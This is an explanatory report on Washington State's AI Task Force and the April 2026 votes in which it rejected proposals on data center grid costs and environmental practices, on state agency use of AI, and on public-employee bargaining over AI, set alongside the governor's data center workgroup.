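# Washington State's AI task force and the data center and labor guardrails it declined to recommend in 2026

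## What did the Washington task force decide, and what kind of body was it?

The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force is a 19-member advisory body that the Legislature created in 2024 to study the uses and risks of artificial intelligence and recommend policy. The Attorney General's Office runs it. On July 1, 2026, the task force released its final report, which made two new recommendations: that Washington set up a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology, and that it regulate companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing personal or emotional conversation. The members had adopted both at their last public meeting, on April 24, 2026 (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026).

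At the same meeting, members turned down three other proposals. The data center proposal dealt with responsible development, including possible protections for customers who share a power grid with data centers. The agency AI proposal would have set guidelines for government use of generative AI and given unions six months' notice of significant changes. The bargaining proposal would have strengthened public employees' right to negotiate over AI that affects their pay, evaluations or job security. The office's announcement covered only the two recommendations that passed.

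A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling they need. Mitchell Williams' *Data Centers/Clean Air Act* (2025), a law firm's note on a draft Washington air-quality order, gives the common definition as a place where computing and networking equipment collects, processes and stores data and gives people access to it. That definition includes data centers that have nothing to do with AI, such as one that holds a bank's records or a hospital's email. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, audio or code on request. Washington law defines it as a system that "generates novel data or content based on a foundation model". A foundation model is a large model that its developers train on broad data so that people can use it for many purposes.

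### The law that created it

The idea for the task force came from Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general and now the governor. Sen. Joe Nguyen, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill at Ferguson's request, and Rep. Travis Couture, a Republican, sponsored a companion bill in the House. The House passed the Senate bill 68 to 28 and the Senate gave final approval 30 to 19, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024). Gov. Jay Inslee signed it on March 18, 2024, and it took effect the same day. The statute is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), which state officials usually shorten to ESSB 5838.

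Legislators required the task force to examine how private companies and public bodies develop and use AI, and to recommend guidelines and possible legislation "to protect Washingtonians' safety, privacy, and civil and intellectual property rights". The law lists seventeen subjects that the findings and recommendations must include, among them guiding principles for AI, high-risk uses, discrimination by algorithms, the legal use of training data, and grants to encourage innovation.

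Most of the proposals that came to a vote in April 2026 clearly fit the law's list of seventeen items. The agency AI proposal falls under the item on appropriate uses and limits for state and local governments. The bargaining proposal fits more loosely, under workforce impacts and the AI tools that employers use in employment decisions. The permanent advisory body responds to legislators' request for recommendations on an ongoing committee to study emerging technologies. None of the items mentions data centers, electricity, or water, and opponents of the data center proposal argued that it was outside the task force's scope. The text of the law does not settle that argument, because it lists what the task force had to cover but does not forbid it to cover more.

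The task force was advisory. It had no power to write rules, spend public money on programs or order an agency to change its practice. It produced three reports for the governor and the Legislature, who were free to ignore them. By the time of the final report, lawmakers had introduced bills on eight of the task force's recommendations and enacted four in whole or in part. A vote against a proposal did not stop any legislator from introducing the same idea as a bill, and a bill on bargaining over AI had already been before the Legislature since 2025. The April votes therefore decided whether a proposal would go to lawmakers with the endorsement of a body that included both parties, business, labor and civil rights groups.

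The preliminary report came out on December 30, 2024 with one recommendation, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The interim report of December 1, 2025 contained eight more, and the final report added two, for a total of eleven. Targeted News Service, which catalogs government documents, lists the final report at 53 pages. Alongside the final report, the Attorney General's Office published a review of existing state and federal AI regulation and a survey of Washington workers about AI at work.

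At the task force's first meeting, in July 2024, Changlin Li of the AI Safety Awareness Group in Seattle told the members that "we must think in months and weeks" and said they should not wait until 2026 to make recommendations, according to The Center Square's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*. The members did issue recommendations along the way, but the proposals on data centers, agency AI and bargaining came to a vote at the last meeting, so there was no later session at which to revise and retry them. The law that created the task force expires on June 30, 2027.

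### Who had a seat

Legislative leaders appointed four of the 19 members, one from each of the two largest caucuses in each chamber. The attorney general appointed the other 15 to seats that the law reserves for particular interests, and had to choose people with experience in technology policy. The membership list below comes from the Attorney General's Office's task force page, which the office updated after the final report.

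| Interest | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 4 | Sen. Marko Liias (D), Sen. Matt Boehnke (R), Rep. Clyde Shavers (D), Rep. Travis Couture (R) |
| State government offices | 4 | Beau Perschbacher (Governor's Office), Yuki Ishizuka (Attorney General's Office), Katy Ruckle (Washington Technology Solutions), Scott Frank (State Auditor) |
| Business | 4 | Amy Harris (Washington Technology Industry Association), Ryan Harkins (Microsoft), Crystal Leatherman (Washington Retail Association), Sean DeWitz (Washington Hospitality Association) |
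| Community advocates | 3 | Tee Sannon (ACLU-Washington), Paula Sardinas (FMS Global Strategies), Vicky Tamaru (buildJUSTLY) |
| LGBTQ+ community | 1 | Leah Koshiyama (Salesforce) |
| Statewide labor organizations | 1 | Cherika Carter (Washington State Labor Council, AFL-CIO) |
| Universities | 1 | Magdalena Balazinska (University of Washington) |
| Public safety | 1 | Chief Darrell Lowe (Redmond Police Department) |

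Washington Technology Solutions, or WaTech, is the agency that sets technology policy for the state government.

Organized labor had one seat and business had four. Another member, Koshiyama, holds the seat for the LGBTQ+ community and works for the software company Salesforce. Four members worked for offices of the state government, which matters because the agency AI proposal and the bargaining proposal were both about government as an employer.

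Federally recognized tribes had no seat on the task force, although the law allowed their representatives to serve on subcommittees. The Attorney General's Office acknowledged the gap and set up a Tribal Advisory Group, according to its *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). It also set up a Business Advisory Group, led by two business associations, but neither group had a vote.

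### How a proposal reached a vote

Subcommittees did the drafting. The law named eight subjects for them, and at the first meeting the members added three more: ethics and governance of AI, transportation, and climate and energy. Eleven proved unwieldy, with overlapping work, and in October 2024 the task force merged them back down to eight:

- Education and workforce
- Public safety
- Health care and accessibility
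- Labor and employment, with transportation
- Government and public sector efficiency, with state security and cybersecurity
- Consumer protection and privacy
- Industry and innovation, with climate and energy
- Ethical and responsible AI, with AI governance

The members therefore took up energy on their own initiative, three months before they merged it into the industry subcommittee. That merged group produced the data center proposal.

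Each subcommittee picked its topics, heard from experts and interested parties, and wrote findings and a recommendation. Drafts it approved went to the full task force. Staff sent drafts to a mailing list of more than 300 people and posted them on the Attorney General's website for comment. The full task force then met in public, took spoken comments, and voted by roll call. Over two years, the subcommittees held more than 75 meetings, many open to the public.

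The final batch of drafts went through an extra round of discussion on April 10, 2026, when the members did not put the contested ones to a final vote. According to two Citizen Portal articles, they asked for more evidence on data centers (*Task force recommends stricter siting and cost allocation for data centers*, 2026) and more flexible wording on notice to unions (*Task force weighs 6‑month labor notice for state AI use*, 2026). Citizen Portal uses AI to summarize public meetings, so its summaries call for caution. The headline of the data center article says the task force recommended stricter rules, but the text reports that no vote took place. Two weeks later the members rejected the proposal.

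The members adopted bylaws in October 2024 that called for consensus where possible. Without consensus, "a vote with a simple majority will suffice." A quorum was ten of the 19 members, and a member who could not attend could send a proxy with at least two hours' written notice.

This rule does not specify which group the simple majority is counted from, though other clauses do. Removing a member for misconduct took a majority of all appointed members, and ending a meeting early took a majority of those in attendance. In ordinary parliamentary usage, a simple majority means more than half of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On that reading, six members could have carried a recommendation at a meeting with a bare quorum. If the phrase meant a majority of all 19 seats, a recommendation would always have needed ten votes. The ambiguity did not affect the 2025 recommendations, which all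 won at least eleven votes.

### The votes of April 24

The only published counts for the April votes come from Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), which is also an AI-written summary and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. It places the meeting on a Thursday, though April 24 was a Friday, and gets Yuki Ishizuka's first initial wrong. It lists the same two recommendations as adopted that the Attorney General's Office does, but the vote counts have no such second source. The office's task force page links to official minutes and a video of the meeting, which are the more reliable record if they differ from the summary.

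The last two columns of the table show how many members would have had to switch from no to yes for the proposal to pass, under each reading of "simple majority".

| Proposal | Result | Yes | No | Abstained | Switches needed (votes cast) | Switches needed (all 19 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companion chatbots | Adopted | No count given | No count given | No count given | – | – |
| 2. Agency AI | Rejected | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
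| 3. Data centers | Rejected | 6 | 10 | No count given | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Bargaining | Rejected | 3 | 12 | No count given | 5 | 7 |
| 5. Permanent advisory body | Adopted | 15 | No count given | No count given | – | – |

The agency AI proposal failed 8 to 9 and would have passed if one member had switched from no to yes. A yes from the abstaining member would only have tied the vote, and a tie would not have passed it. The data center proposal needed three members to switch, since two would have left it tied at 8 to 8. The bargaining proposal needed five, a third of everyone who voted on it.

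Attendance might also have changed the result, but only for one of the three proposals. The agency AI tally accounts for 18 members. If the member who abstained and the one missing from the tally had both voted yes, the proposal would have passed 10 to 9, which is enough under either reading of the bylaws. Three members are missing from the data center tally, and that proposal would have failed 9 to 10 even if all three had voted for it. Four are missing from the bargaining tally, and with their support that proposal would still have failed 7 to 12.

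This was a break from the task force's earlier votes. Its eight earlier recommendations passed with between 11 and 15 votes in favor, according to the roll calls in its interim report (Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, 2025). Members cast five no votes across all eight, three of them on an item about police use of AI, compared with 31 across the three proposals rejected in April 2026. Labor as a subject had not been the problem, since members approved a recommendation for an advisory group on AI in the workplace in September 2025, with 13 in favor, two abstaining and nobody against.

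Citizen Portal does not break down the April votes by name, but opposition to the bargaining proposal extended beyond business and state government. Even if all four business members and all four members from state offices voted against it, the other four no votes must have come from the legislators, the community advocates, the university, the police chief, Koshiyama or the labor representative. The labor subcommittee, whose co-chair Carter presented the proposal to the full task force, had four members when the interim report came out, one more than the three votes the proposal received.

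## Why do data centers worry electricity customers and communities in Washington?

Washington has no official list of its data centers, so counts vary. A July 2026 inventory found 29 large ones operating and ten more planned, according to *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises cities and counties. The environmental justice group Front and Centered compiled its own list for a study that month and counted 81.

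The biggest cluster of data centers is in Quincy, a town of about 8,500 people in Grant County, in the dry farmland of central Washington near the Columbia River. Microsoft owns 21 data center buildings there and six other companies run campuses, according to *Washington Farmers Say Land Being Stolen for Data Centers*, a Seattle Times story that appears in Government Technology. Moses Lake, East Wenatchee and Malaga, in the same part of the state, have data centers or are getting them. Across the Cascade mountains, around Puget Sound, Seattle has about 30 small data centers, and Tukwila and Puyallup have larger ones.

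Cheap hydropower drew data centers to the Columbia basin. Grant County gets most of its electricity from two dams, Priest Rapids and Wanapum. Both belong to Grant PUD, a public utility district, which is a nonprofit utility with locally elected commissioners. Many of the data centers arrived in the 2000s, and Grant PUD credits low-cost utility service and land, as well as welcoming local governments.

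The cheap surplus has run out. The two dams produce about 1,000 average megawatts (an average megawatt is one megawatt running continuously for a year), and the district has rights to 63 percent of that, or roughly 630. Its customers used about 757 average megawatts in 2025. Eight data center operators accounted for about 280, or 37 percent. Everyone else in the county used about 477, which the district's share of the dams would have covered with some 150 to spare. With the data centers, the district has to get part of its power elsewhere.

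### How much more power the industry may need

Data centers use 6 percent of Washington's energy, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*, and the worry is that their use will grow. Samayoa (2026) reported in *Federal council recommends big push for more Northwest electricity generation* that the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for the electricity needs of Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington, expects data centers to need about 4 gigawatts more by 2030. If they drew that much around the clock, it would equal nearly a fifth of the region's 2024 demand, which The Spokesman-Review puts at about 22,000 average megawatts. The council's draft plan calls for 11 gigawatts of new generation by 2032 to meet growth from all sources, while the region took a decade to add its last 10 gigawatts.

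These forecasts depend heavily on guesses about which projects will be built. For a utility expecting its first large data centers, the medium forecast in the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Technical Appendix F* assumes that 80 percent of the projected load will materialize. The low forecast can assume as little as 40 percent, and the high one can include every announced project. All three show a good chance of rapid near-term growth, but they become much less certain after 2030.

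Such demand can fall sharply when applying becomes more expensive, as Grant PUD found when it raised its application fees in early 2025. The fee for a 20-megawatt request rose from $300,000 ($15,000 per megawatt) to $3.2 million ($160,000 per megawatt). Requests fell from 2,191 megawatts to 692, according to Schweizer (2026), *With fewer applicants, Grant PUD trying to fill what's left*. The remaining 692 megawatts is still close to the entire county's average use.

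Something similar happened in Seattle. In spring 2026, four companies approached the city's utility about five data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 megawatts, about a third of what the city uses on an average day. Two of the developers withdrew within weeks after a public backlash, Government Technology reported. One was Sabey, which had asked for 68 megawatts at its Tukwila site. In both places, planned demand disappeared before the utility had built anything to serve it, when losing that demand costs the least.

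### How one customer's costs reach everyone else

A utility has a monopoly in its territory and in return must generally serve anyone there who asks for power. When a company applies for a very large connection, the utility may need a new substation, a transmission line or more generation. It typically borrows the money and repays it over decades from customers' bills. If the new customer buys as much power as planned, its bills can cover the new equipment. If the customer arrives late, uses less or leaves, the utility still owes the same loan payments and has to collect the difference from its other customers, which is called a cost shift. Equipment that has lost the customer it was built for is called a stranded asset.

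In a hypothetical case, a utility with 50,000 other customers spends $300 million on lines and a substation for one data center and recovers the cost over 30 years, or $10 million a year before interest. The data center pays in proportion to the power it uses, and nobody else uses the capacity it leaves idle.

| What happens | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Extra cost per other customer |
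|---|---|---|---|
| It opens on time and at full size | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| It opens three years late | $0 until it opens | $10 million for three years | $200 a year |
| It uses half the power it asked for | $5 million | $5 million | $100 a year |
| It leaves after ten years | $0 after it leaves | $10 million for the last 20 years | $200 a year |

Interest makes this worse. At 5 percent, the yearly payment would be about $19.5 million, so the extra costs would nearly double.

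A contract can prevent most of this. The utility can require the data center to pay its $10 million a year whether or not it uses the power, and to pay off the remaining balance if it leaves. It can also demand a deposit or a guarantee in case the company goes bankrupt. Ordinary bills offer less protection. Grant PUD's large customers pay a demand charge based on their highest use in the billing period, which helps cover the cost of equipment for peak loads, but a customer that leaves stops paying it.

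The example also assumes that the capacity sits idle. In a place like Quincy, with a long line of applicants, another company would probably take over a vacant connection. The more serious risk is an industry-wide downturn, when several data centers might cut back at once and no applicants would be waiting to replace them.

Costs can also shift to other customers when a data center stays and pays for its own lines, because the extra electricity it needs may cost more than the utility's existing supply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utility sells 100 units of hydropower at 3 cents each and has to buy 50 more at 9 cents for a data center. If all customers pay the average, the price rises from 3 cents to 5. Grant PUD tries to avoid this by giving households, small businesses and farms first claim on its cheapest power.

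Data centers can affect other utilities too. Chelan PUD, Grant's neighbor, has an average load of about 228 megawatts and requests for another 1,428. It sells most of the power from its dams to utilities such as Puget Sound Energy, and the income keeps local rates down. Its general manager wrote in a letter that using more power locally leaves less to sell. The letter appears in the Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025), the preliminary report of a panel that Governor Bob Ferguson set up to study the industry. Utilities also compete with technology companies for new power supplies. In early 2026, Amazon outbid Puget Sound Energy for a large solar farm in Oregon, according to *How Washington state lawmakers are trying to regulate data centers* (Ford, 2026).

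### Has it happened in Washington?

There is little sign so far that data centers have raised residential rates in Grant County. Rates there rose 55 percent from 2006 to 2026, from 4.12 to 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the state average rose 105 percent, to 14.95 cents. These are Grant PUD's own figures, and they cannot show what rates would have been without data centers. They also mostly cover years when the district still had surplus hydropower.

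The next round of growth will cost more. Power lines into Quincy are nearly full, and Grant PUD is building new ones to raise their capacity from 372 megawatts to 750. Grant PUD's *Commission summary, 6/14/2022* (2022) put the cost at $140 million, and the estimate is now about $260 million. Microsoft, the town's largest operator, has committed more than $2.6 million, or about 1 percent, according to court records. Households will not necessarily pay the rest, because the district's policy is that large users pay for the equipment their growth requires. But if large users pay through their rates over many years, the policy protects other customers only while those users stay.

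The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, denies that its members put other customers at risk. In its letter to the governor's panel, it argued that large customers spread a utility's fixed costs over more sales and can lower everyone's rates. It cited an estimate by the California utility PG&E that 10 gigawatts of new data centers could cut average electricity costs by more than 10 percent. It also cited a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, in which average prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in states with significant growth in demand.

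The argument is sound where a grid has spare capacity, because the new customer helps pay for existing equipment. It is weaker where a utility must build new lines and buy more expensive power for each new data center, as in Grant County today. In that case, other customers benefit only if the data center pays at least the full cost of the added lines and power. The coalition says its members are committed to doing that, so the main remaining dispute is whether the state should require it.

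### Water, diesel, fish and land

The governor's panel found that data centers can need substantial amounts of water, depending on their size and cooling method. It gave no statewide total and recommended that the state require annual reports of water use. Centeris, which runs the Puyallup site, told the panel that it cools with air and uses water only above a certain temperature. The Data Center Coalition pointed to Virginia, where legislative auditors found that 83 percent of data centers used no more water than a large office building. Virginia is much wetter than the Columbia basin, so the same volume could matter more in Quincy. Sites are also hard to compare because the coalition regards cooling systems as trade secrets.

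Air pollution comes mainly from backup generators, which usually burn diesel. According to the coalition, operators' contracts require data centers to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Front and Centered cited a health assessment that put emissions from 13 additional generators at Sabey's Quincy site at more than 9 tons of nitrogen oxides and 2 tons of fine particles, but the group did not state the period. State regulators had proposed a general order for the Quincy and Wenatchee area that would allow up to 21 emergency generators per site under standard conditions. Front and Centered objected that such an order skips reviewing each location and can miss the combined effect of many sites close together.

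One way to relieve a strained grid is to have large customers cut their use when power is short. The coalition says that data centers cannot switch off and would run their generators instead, which could mean more diesel exhaust in Quincy. The state's Department of Ecology told the panel that several developers had proposed fossil fuels as the main power source for their sites because they could not get enough electricity through the existing lines.

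Tribes in the Columbia basin are concerned about data centers' effect on salmon. Treaties with the United States reserve fishing rights to the Yakama Nation and other tribes, and the dams that power data centers also impede migrating fish. Dam operators can help young salmon by spilling water over a dam, but that water then generates no electricity. The panel found that more demand for hydropower is "likely contrary to the efforts" of the tribes and the state to restore fisheries. It did not estimate the size of the effect, and it would be hard to separate the effect of data centers from that of other uses of the same power.

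Front and Centered also compared the locations of the 81 data centers with a state map that ranks census tracts from 1 to 10 by environmental health risks. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or above. That is modestly more than an even spread would produce, since each rank covers a tenth of the state's tracts and about 40 percent therefore score that high. Inside Climate News reported that more than half of the data centers were in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color. Neither figure measures harm from the data centers, and many of the tracts may have had high scores before the data centers arrived.

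New power lines also affect landowners. Grant PUD's most important new line to Quincy will run 31 miles from Wanapum Dam and cross 112 parcels, 34 of them with homes. Two of the alternative routes would have affected fewer than ten homes, but the district rejected them because they needed more permits and would have taken longer. It has gone to court for the right to use parts of nine properties. It offered one family $2,415 for a third of an acre of front lawn, a quarter of the market value, arguing that it is taking only a permanent right to use the land, not the land itself.

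### What communities gain

Quincy has also benefited greatly from data centers. The city's property tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of assessed value in 2006 to 88 cents in 2025, which lowers the city's part of the bill on a house assessed at $300,000 from $936 a year to $263. The Washington Department of Revenue lists a new high school, hospital, city hall and fire station among the town's improvements, and sidewalks on about 80 percent of the streets, up from 5 percent. Data centers reportedly provide about 75 percent of Quincy's property tax revenue, according to MRSC, so the city also depends on the industry staying.

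Data centers have created about 900 direct jobs in Quincy. Statewide, the accounting firm PwC counted 8,990 direct jobs in 2023 and estimated that the industry contributed $1.8 billion in state and local taxes, including indirect effects. The Data Center Coalition paid for PwC's study.

Unions care more about the construction jobs. The electrical workers' union said that about 1,000 electricians were working on data center projects in Washington in July 2025 and that 300 apprentices were in training. Nearly 10,000 construction workers were unemployed at the start of that year. The state's building trades council therefore opposed rules that might send projects elsewhere, but it agreed that general ratepayers should not pay large users' costs.

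The benefits of data centers often go to different people than the risks do. Property tax revenue goes to the places where the buildings stand, but grid costs can reach all of a utility's customers and, through the wholesale market, households in counties with no data centers.

### What the governor's panel recommended

Ferguson created the panel, the Data Center Workgroup, by Executive Order 25-05 on February 3, 2025, and the Department of Revenue led it. Its 33 members included state agencies, four utilities, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Sabey, the Data Center Coalition, construction unions, environmental groups and the Yakama Nation. Four legislators took part without a vote. Two participants, Sen. Matt Boehnke and Beau Perschbacher of the Governor's Office, also sat on the AI task force.

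The workgroup delivered a preliminary report on December 1, 2025, with 31 findings and eight recommendations. It found that data centers are the largest source of expected growth in electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest and that they pose risks to other customers. Members agreed that regulators and utility boards already have tools to manage those risks but disagreed on whether the tools are enough.

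The recommendation on ratepayers called for model tariffs (a utility's published prices and conditions for a class of customer) or contracts for very large new customers. These customers would pay for their own connections and for any generation and lines needed to serve them, including the cost of stranded assets. The Utilities and Transportation Commission (UTC) would develop the models for the investor-owned utilities it regulates, and consumer-owned utilities would develop their own. Other recommendations covered annual water reports, better forecasts, a state body to support new transmission lines, and faster permits for clean energy.

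Chelan PUD voted against the ratepayer recommendation even though it shares the aim. It already requires large customers to pay for their connections, and it argued that a statewide model would take decisions away from locally elected commissioners. The only recommendation to fail, by 11 votes to 12, would have extended the state's data center tax exemption to every county and tied it to new clean energy. Some members wanted only the wider exemption, while others wanted only the clean energy condition.

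Ferguson's office called the report preliminary because it had told the Department of Revenue to consult the tribes before issuing a final version. According to MRSC, the final version had still not been issued in August 2026 because the consultation was unfinished. When the task force took up its own data center proposal in April, its members could draw on the preliminary report, which included written objections from the industry and the utilities.

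## What did the data center proposal ask for, and why did it fail?

The data center proposal had two main requests. The Department of Ecology, the state's environmental regulator, would develop best practices to protect water, air quality and tribal treaty rights and to make sure communities could take part. Data center companies would pay for the transmission and distribution line upgrades their projects require.

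The members rejected it on April 24, 2026. In the reported debate, few people criticized either idea on its merits. The main objection was that the governor's workgroup, the Utilities and Transportation Commission (UTC) or the local utilities should handle data centers instead.

### Where the proposal came from

Most of the data center proposal was not new. In December 2025 the governor's workgroup had recommended that the state direct and fund Ecology to study data centers and develop best practices for siting and operating them. The idea goes back at least to October 2025, when the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) published a list with the same instruction. The department said the study would address water, air, and tribal rights and resources. The water topics included the chance that discharges could overload a town's system and send untreated water into rivers, and the air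 topics included greenhouse gases and the combined emissions of several sites.

Paula Sardinas presented the proposal to the task force on April 10. Sardinas, one of the task force's three community advocates, co-chaired the subcommittee on industry, innovation, climate and energy. According to Citizen Portal, the presentation cited the workgroup's preliminary report, which probably explains the resemblance.

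The table compares the workgroup's recommendations with the two versions of the proposal. The April columns are based on Citizen Portal's AI-written summaries of the drafts, not the drafts themselves.

| Subject | Workgroup, December 2025 | Proposal on April 10 | Proposal on April 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practices | Ecology studies water, air and tribal rights, then develops best practices | Ecology develops best practices on water, air and tribal treaty rights | "Data-center guidance" |
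| Who takes part | Permitting agencies, industry, tribes, local government, utilities and other interested parties | Communities | Not reported |
| Grid costs | Large new customers pay for their connections and for the generation and lines needed to serve them | Companies pay direct and indirect costs of transmission and distribution upgrades | "Possible ratepayer protections" |
| Electricity use | Findings on growth in demand and limits of the grid | Energy demand among the findings | References to electricity use cut, or about to be |

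The task force's version seems to have been narrower on costs. The workgroup wanted large customers to pay for new generation as well as new lines, through model tariffs or contracts. The reported draft mentions only transmission and distribution, which leaves out the cost of buying extra power. The phrase "indirect costs" might have covered some of that, but Citizen Portal does not explain what Sardinas meant by it. It could also have meant a smaller expense, such as strengthening a shared line some distance from the site.

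Even if the members had adopted the proposal, it would not have affected any data center right away. The Legislature would have had to pass a law or put money in the budget, and Ecology would then have had to write the best practices. Best practices are normally guidance, so a developer could have ignored them unless a statute, a permit or a local zoning rule required compliance. The request on grid costs was stronger because it specified who should pay, but legislators or utility boards would still have had to turn it into rates and contracts.

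### The April 10 discussion

Sardinas argued that the proposal balanced the economic benefits of data centers against their demands on water, energy and communities. It was "a Washington‑based recommendation", meant to keep the benefits and accountability local. Sardinas cited the workgroup's report and an environmental justice study on water demand and local impacts.

Members wanted better evidence before they voted. Some asked for clearer sources for certain findings, and one speaker pointed out that a citation led to an AI-generated website. Citizen Portal does not identify the website or the finding it was cited for, so it is hard to tell how much the error mattered. It was embarrassing for a body that advises the state on AI, but it was easy to fix by finding a proper source or dropping the finding.

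Members also asked whether Washington's existing power supply and transmission lines could support more data centers, and whether data centers might lead to new power generation. They requested an analysis of where companies are building and whether the sites burden underserved communities more than others.

The workgroup had already answered part of this, and a subcommittee could have quickly added its findings to the draft. The workgroup found that the power system was constrained and that the limits of the Northwest's transmission network were a significant obstacle to getting more clean electricity. It also found that data center operators and renewable energy developers had together bought and built many times more clean energy worldwide than Washington's utilities had, but that some operators would rather be ordinary utility customers than manage their own electricity supply. Its members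 disagreed about whether small nuclear reactors would be ready in time to help.

The question about siting was harder. Front and Centered's comparison of 81 data centers with the state's environmental health map came out in July 2026, about three months after the vote. Sardinas's environmental justice study may have addressed some of the same issues, but Citizen Portal reported that members still wanted more on the subject.

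Members also wanted the division of work among agencies to be considered. The Department of Ecology might lead on environmental issues, for example, while the Department of Commerce or another agency handled economic ones. The subcommittee had two weeks to revise the draft before the vote.

That was very little time for a subject the task force had planned to study since the previous year. The Washington State Attorney General's Office publicly lists joint subcommittee meetings in November and December 2025 for the group that worked on companion chatbots, but none for the industry and energy group after June 2025. The list leaves out many subcommittee meetings, so the industry and energy group may well have met in private. Even so, outsiders had less chance to find the weak sources before the full task force did.

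### What happened to the references to electricity?

The clearest sign of a change between the two meetings is a comment from a member of the public, Mary Joyce, who founded a policy consulting firm. On April 24, she expressed some concern about the removal of the draft's mentions of electricity. According to Citizen Portal, she welcomed the attention to marginalized communities but warned that the cut could "pretend that there's not an energy issue".

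Joyce's remark could refer to an edit the subcommittee had already made or to one that members were still considering. Either way, the version that went to a vote still addressed electricity. Citizen Portal describes it as including possible ratepayer protections, and an industry speaker objected that it dealt with electricity rates. The draft may have lost its description of how much power data centers use but kept something about who should pay.

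If so, the edit did more harm than good. It would have made the reason for the request on grid costs harder to follow, because readers need to know how much power data centers use to see why other customers might need protection. It also does not seem to have won over the opponents, who kept objecting to the electricity part.

### The objections on April 24

Charlie Brown, who spoke for a coalition of data center companies, urged members not to adopt the proposal. Brown called it "outside the scope" of the task force and said electricity rate issues belonged with the UTC or local utilities. Several members made similar arguments, and some preferred the governor's workgroup.

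Rose Feliciano of TechNet, a technology industry group, asked for analysis specific to Washington and for recommendations that matched existing law. Citizen Portal does not make clear whether she meant the data center proposal. If so, the request was a little odd, because the workgroup had just spent months on that kind of analysis, with help from industry.

Joyce's comment is the only reply on data centers that Citizen Portal reports from that meeting. There may have been others in a long debate, but the summary includes no member's defense of the proposal and doesn't show how each member voted. The most likely opponents were the four business members, Leah Koshiyama of Salesforce and the two Republican legislators. They could have cast at most seven of the ten no votes, so at least three came from the Democratic legislators, the state offices, the university, the police chief, labor or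 the community advocates.

The votes of Beau Perschbacher, of the Governor's Office, and Sen. Matt Boehnke would be especially interesting because both had taken part in the workgroup and knew well how much the proposal overlapped with its report. Perschbacher had also signed the report's introduction and sat on the subcommittee that produced the proposal. Either could have voted yes because the workgroup had already backed the ideas, or no because a second endorsement seemed unnecessary.

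### Was it really outside the task force's scope?

Both sides can find support in the 2024 law. The Washington State Legislature told the task force to "examine the development and use of artificial intelligence" by companies and public bodies. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, so studying data centers fits that instruction. The law also required the task force's review of policy issues to cover AI's benefits and risks "to the public broadly".

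The instruction on recommendations is narrower. The recommendations were supposed to cover guidelines and possible laws "for the use and regulation of artificial intelligence systems", to protect people's safety, privacy, and civil and intellectual property rights. The law defines AI as machine learning and related technologies that perform tasks associated with human intelligence, which covers software but not substations or cooling systems. Higher electricity bills are also not an obvious threat to safety, privacy or civil rights, though clean air and water more plausibly count as safety matters. The opponents' argument is therefore strongest against the request on grid costs.

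Another difficulty for supporters is deciding which data centers to cover. Data centers also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, so rules for all of them would reach well past the task force's subject. But rules only for AI data centers would be awkward to apply, because the same building can hold servers for AI and for other work, and an operator can change what they do. At a site that rents space to several companies, the owner may not know how much of the work is AI.

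Still, the members had treated energy as part of their work almost from the beginning. A Climate and Energy subcommittee met on August 14, 2024, less than three weeks after the task force's first meeting. The law let members define their subcommittees' subjects and introduced its own list with "including, but not limited to". It did limit their scope, since the subcommittees were supposed to advise on the findings and recommendations the law required. But given the subcommittee's name, its writing about energy should not have surprised anyone in April 2026.

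The Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) weakens the scope objection. It named two subjects for the final months of work: companion chatbots, which led to an adopted recommendation, and climate and energy, including "the increased investments in data centers in Washington State". The report said that Washington was among the top ten states for data center leasing and that net leasing activity in the central part of the state had tripled in 2024. It warned that the new demand could double or triple existing electrical loads and put pressure on water supplies, treaty-protected resources and sacred sites along the Columbia River. It also mentioned the governor's workgroup, so the task force knew that another body was studying the same subject.

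In its interim report, the Washington State AI Task Force promised only to examine data centers, so members could do that and still recommend nothing. But they could not easily say that the subject had always been outside their scope. The task force's survey of AI laws elsewhere had included a California bill meant to keep residential customers from paying data centers' power costs, and its Tribal Advisory Group had heard concerns about the industry's energy use.

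Earlier votes also suggest that the members took a relaxed view of the task force's scope. In August 2025 they adopted principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. One is that operating AI systems "should not cause harm to human life, health, property or the environment". A month later they voted 14 to 0 for a recommendation on education that included wider access to broadband. Like data centers, broadband is physical infrastructure with many uses besides AI. These votes did not oblige the members to support the data center proposal, but they make a strict reading of the law look rather selective.

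### Would another body have handled it better?

The argument for leaving data centers to specialists has some merit. The workgroup included utilities and the chair of the UTC, and it had received more than 1,000 public comments. Few people on the AI task force had comparable experience with utility rates. Slightly different advice from two state bodies on who pays for generation might also have confused legislators.

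By April 2026, however, the workgroup had debated the subject and voted. A majority had backed both best practices from Ecology and making large users pay for the grid costs they cause, so members who deferred to the workgroup were deferring to a body that largely agreed with the proposal. Only the governor's consultation with tribes remained. That might have been a better reason to wait, though nobody in the reported debate argued this. The proposal dealt with treaty rights, tribes had no vote on the task force, and the state had not finished asking them about the workgroup's version.

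The UTC had authority over only part of what the proposal covered. It does not set rates for Grant PUD, which supplies the data centers in Quincy, and it does not write the state's rules on air and water pollution, which the Ecology part of the proposal addressed. If the subcommittee did cut most of the language about electricity, much of what remained was outside the UTC's authority.

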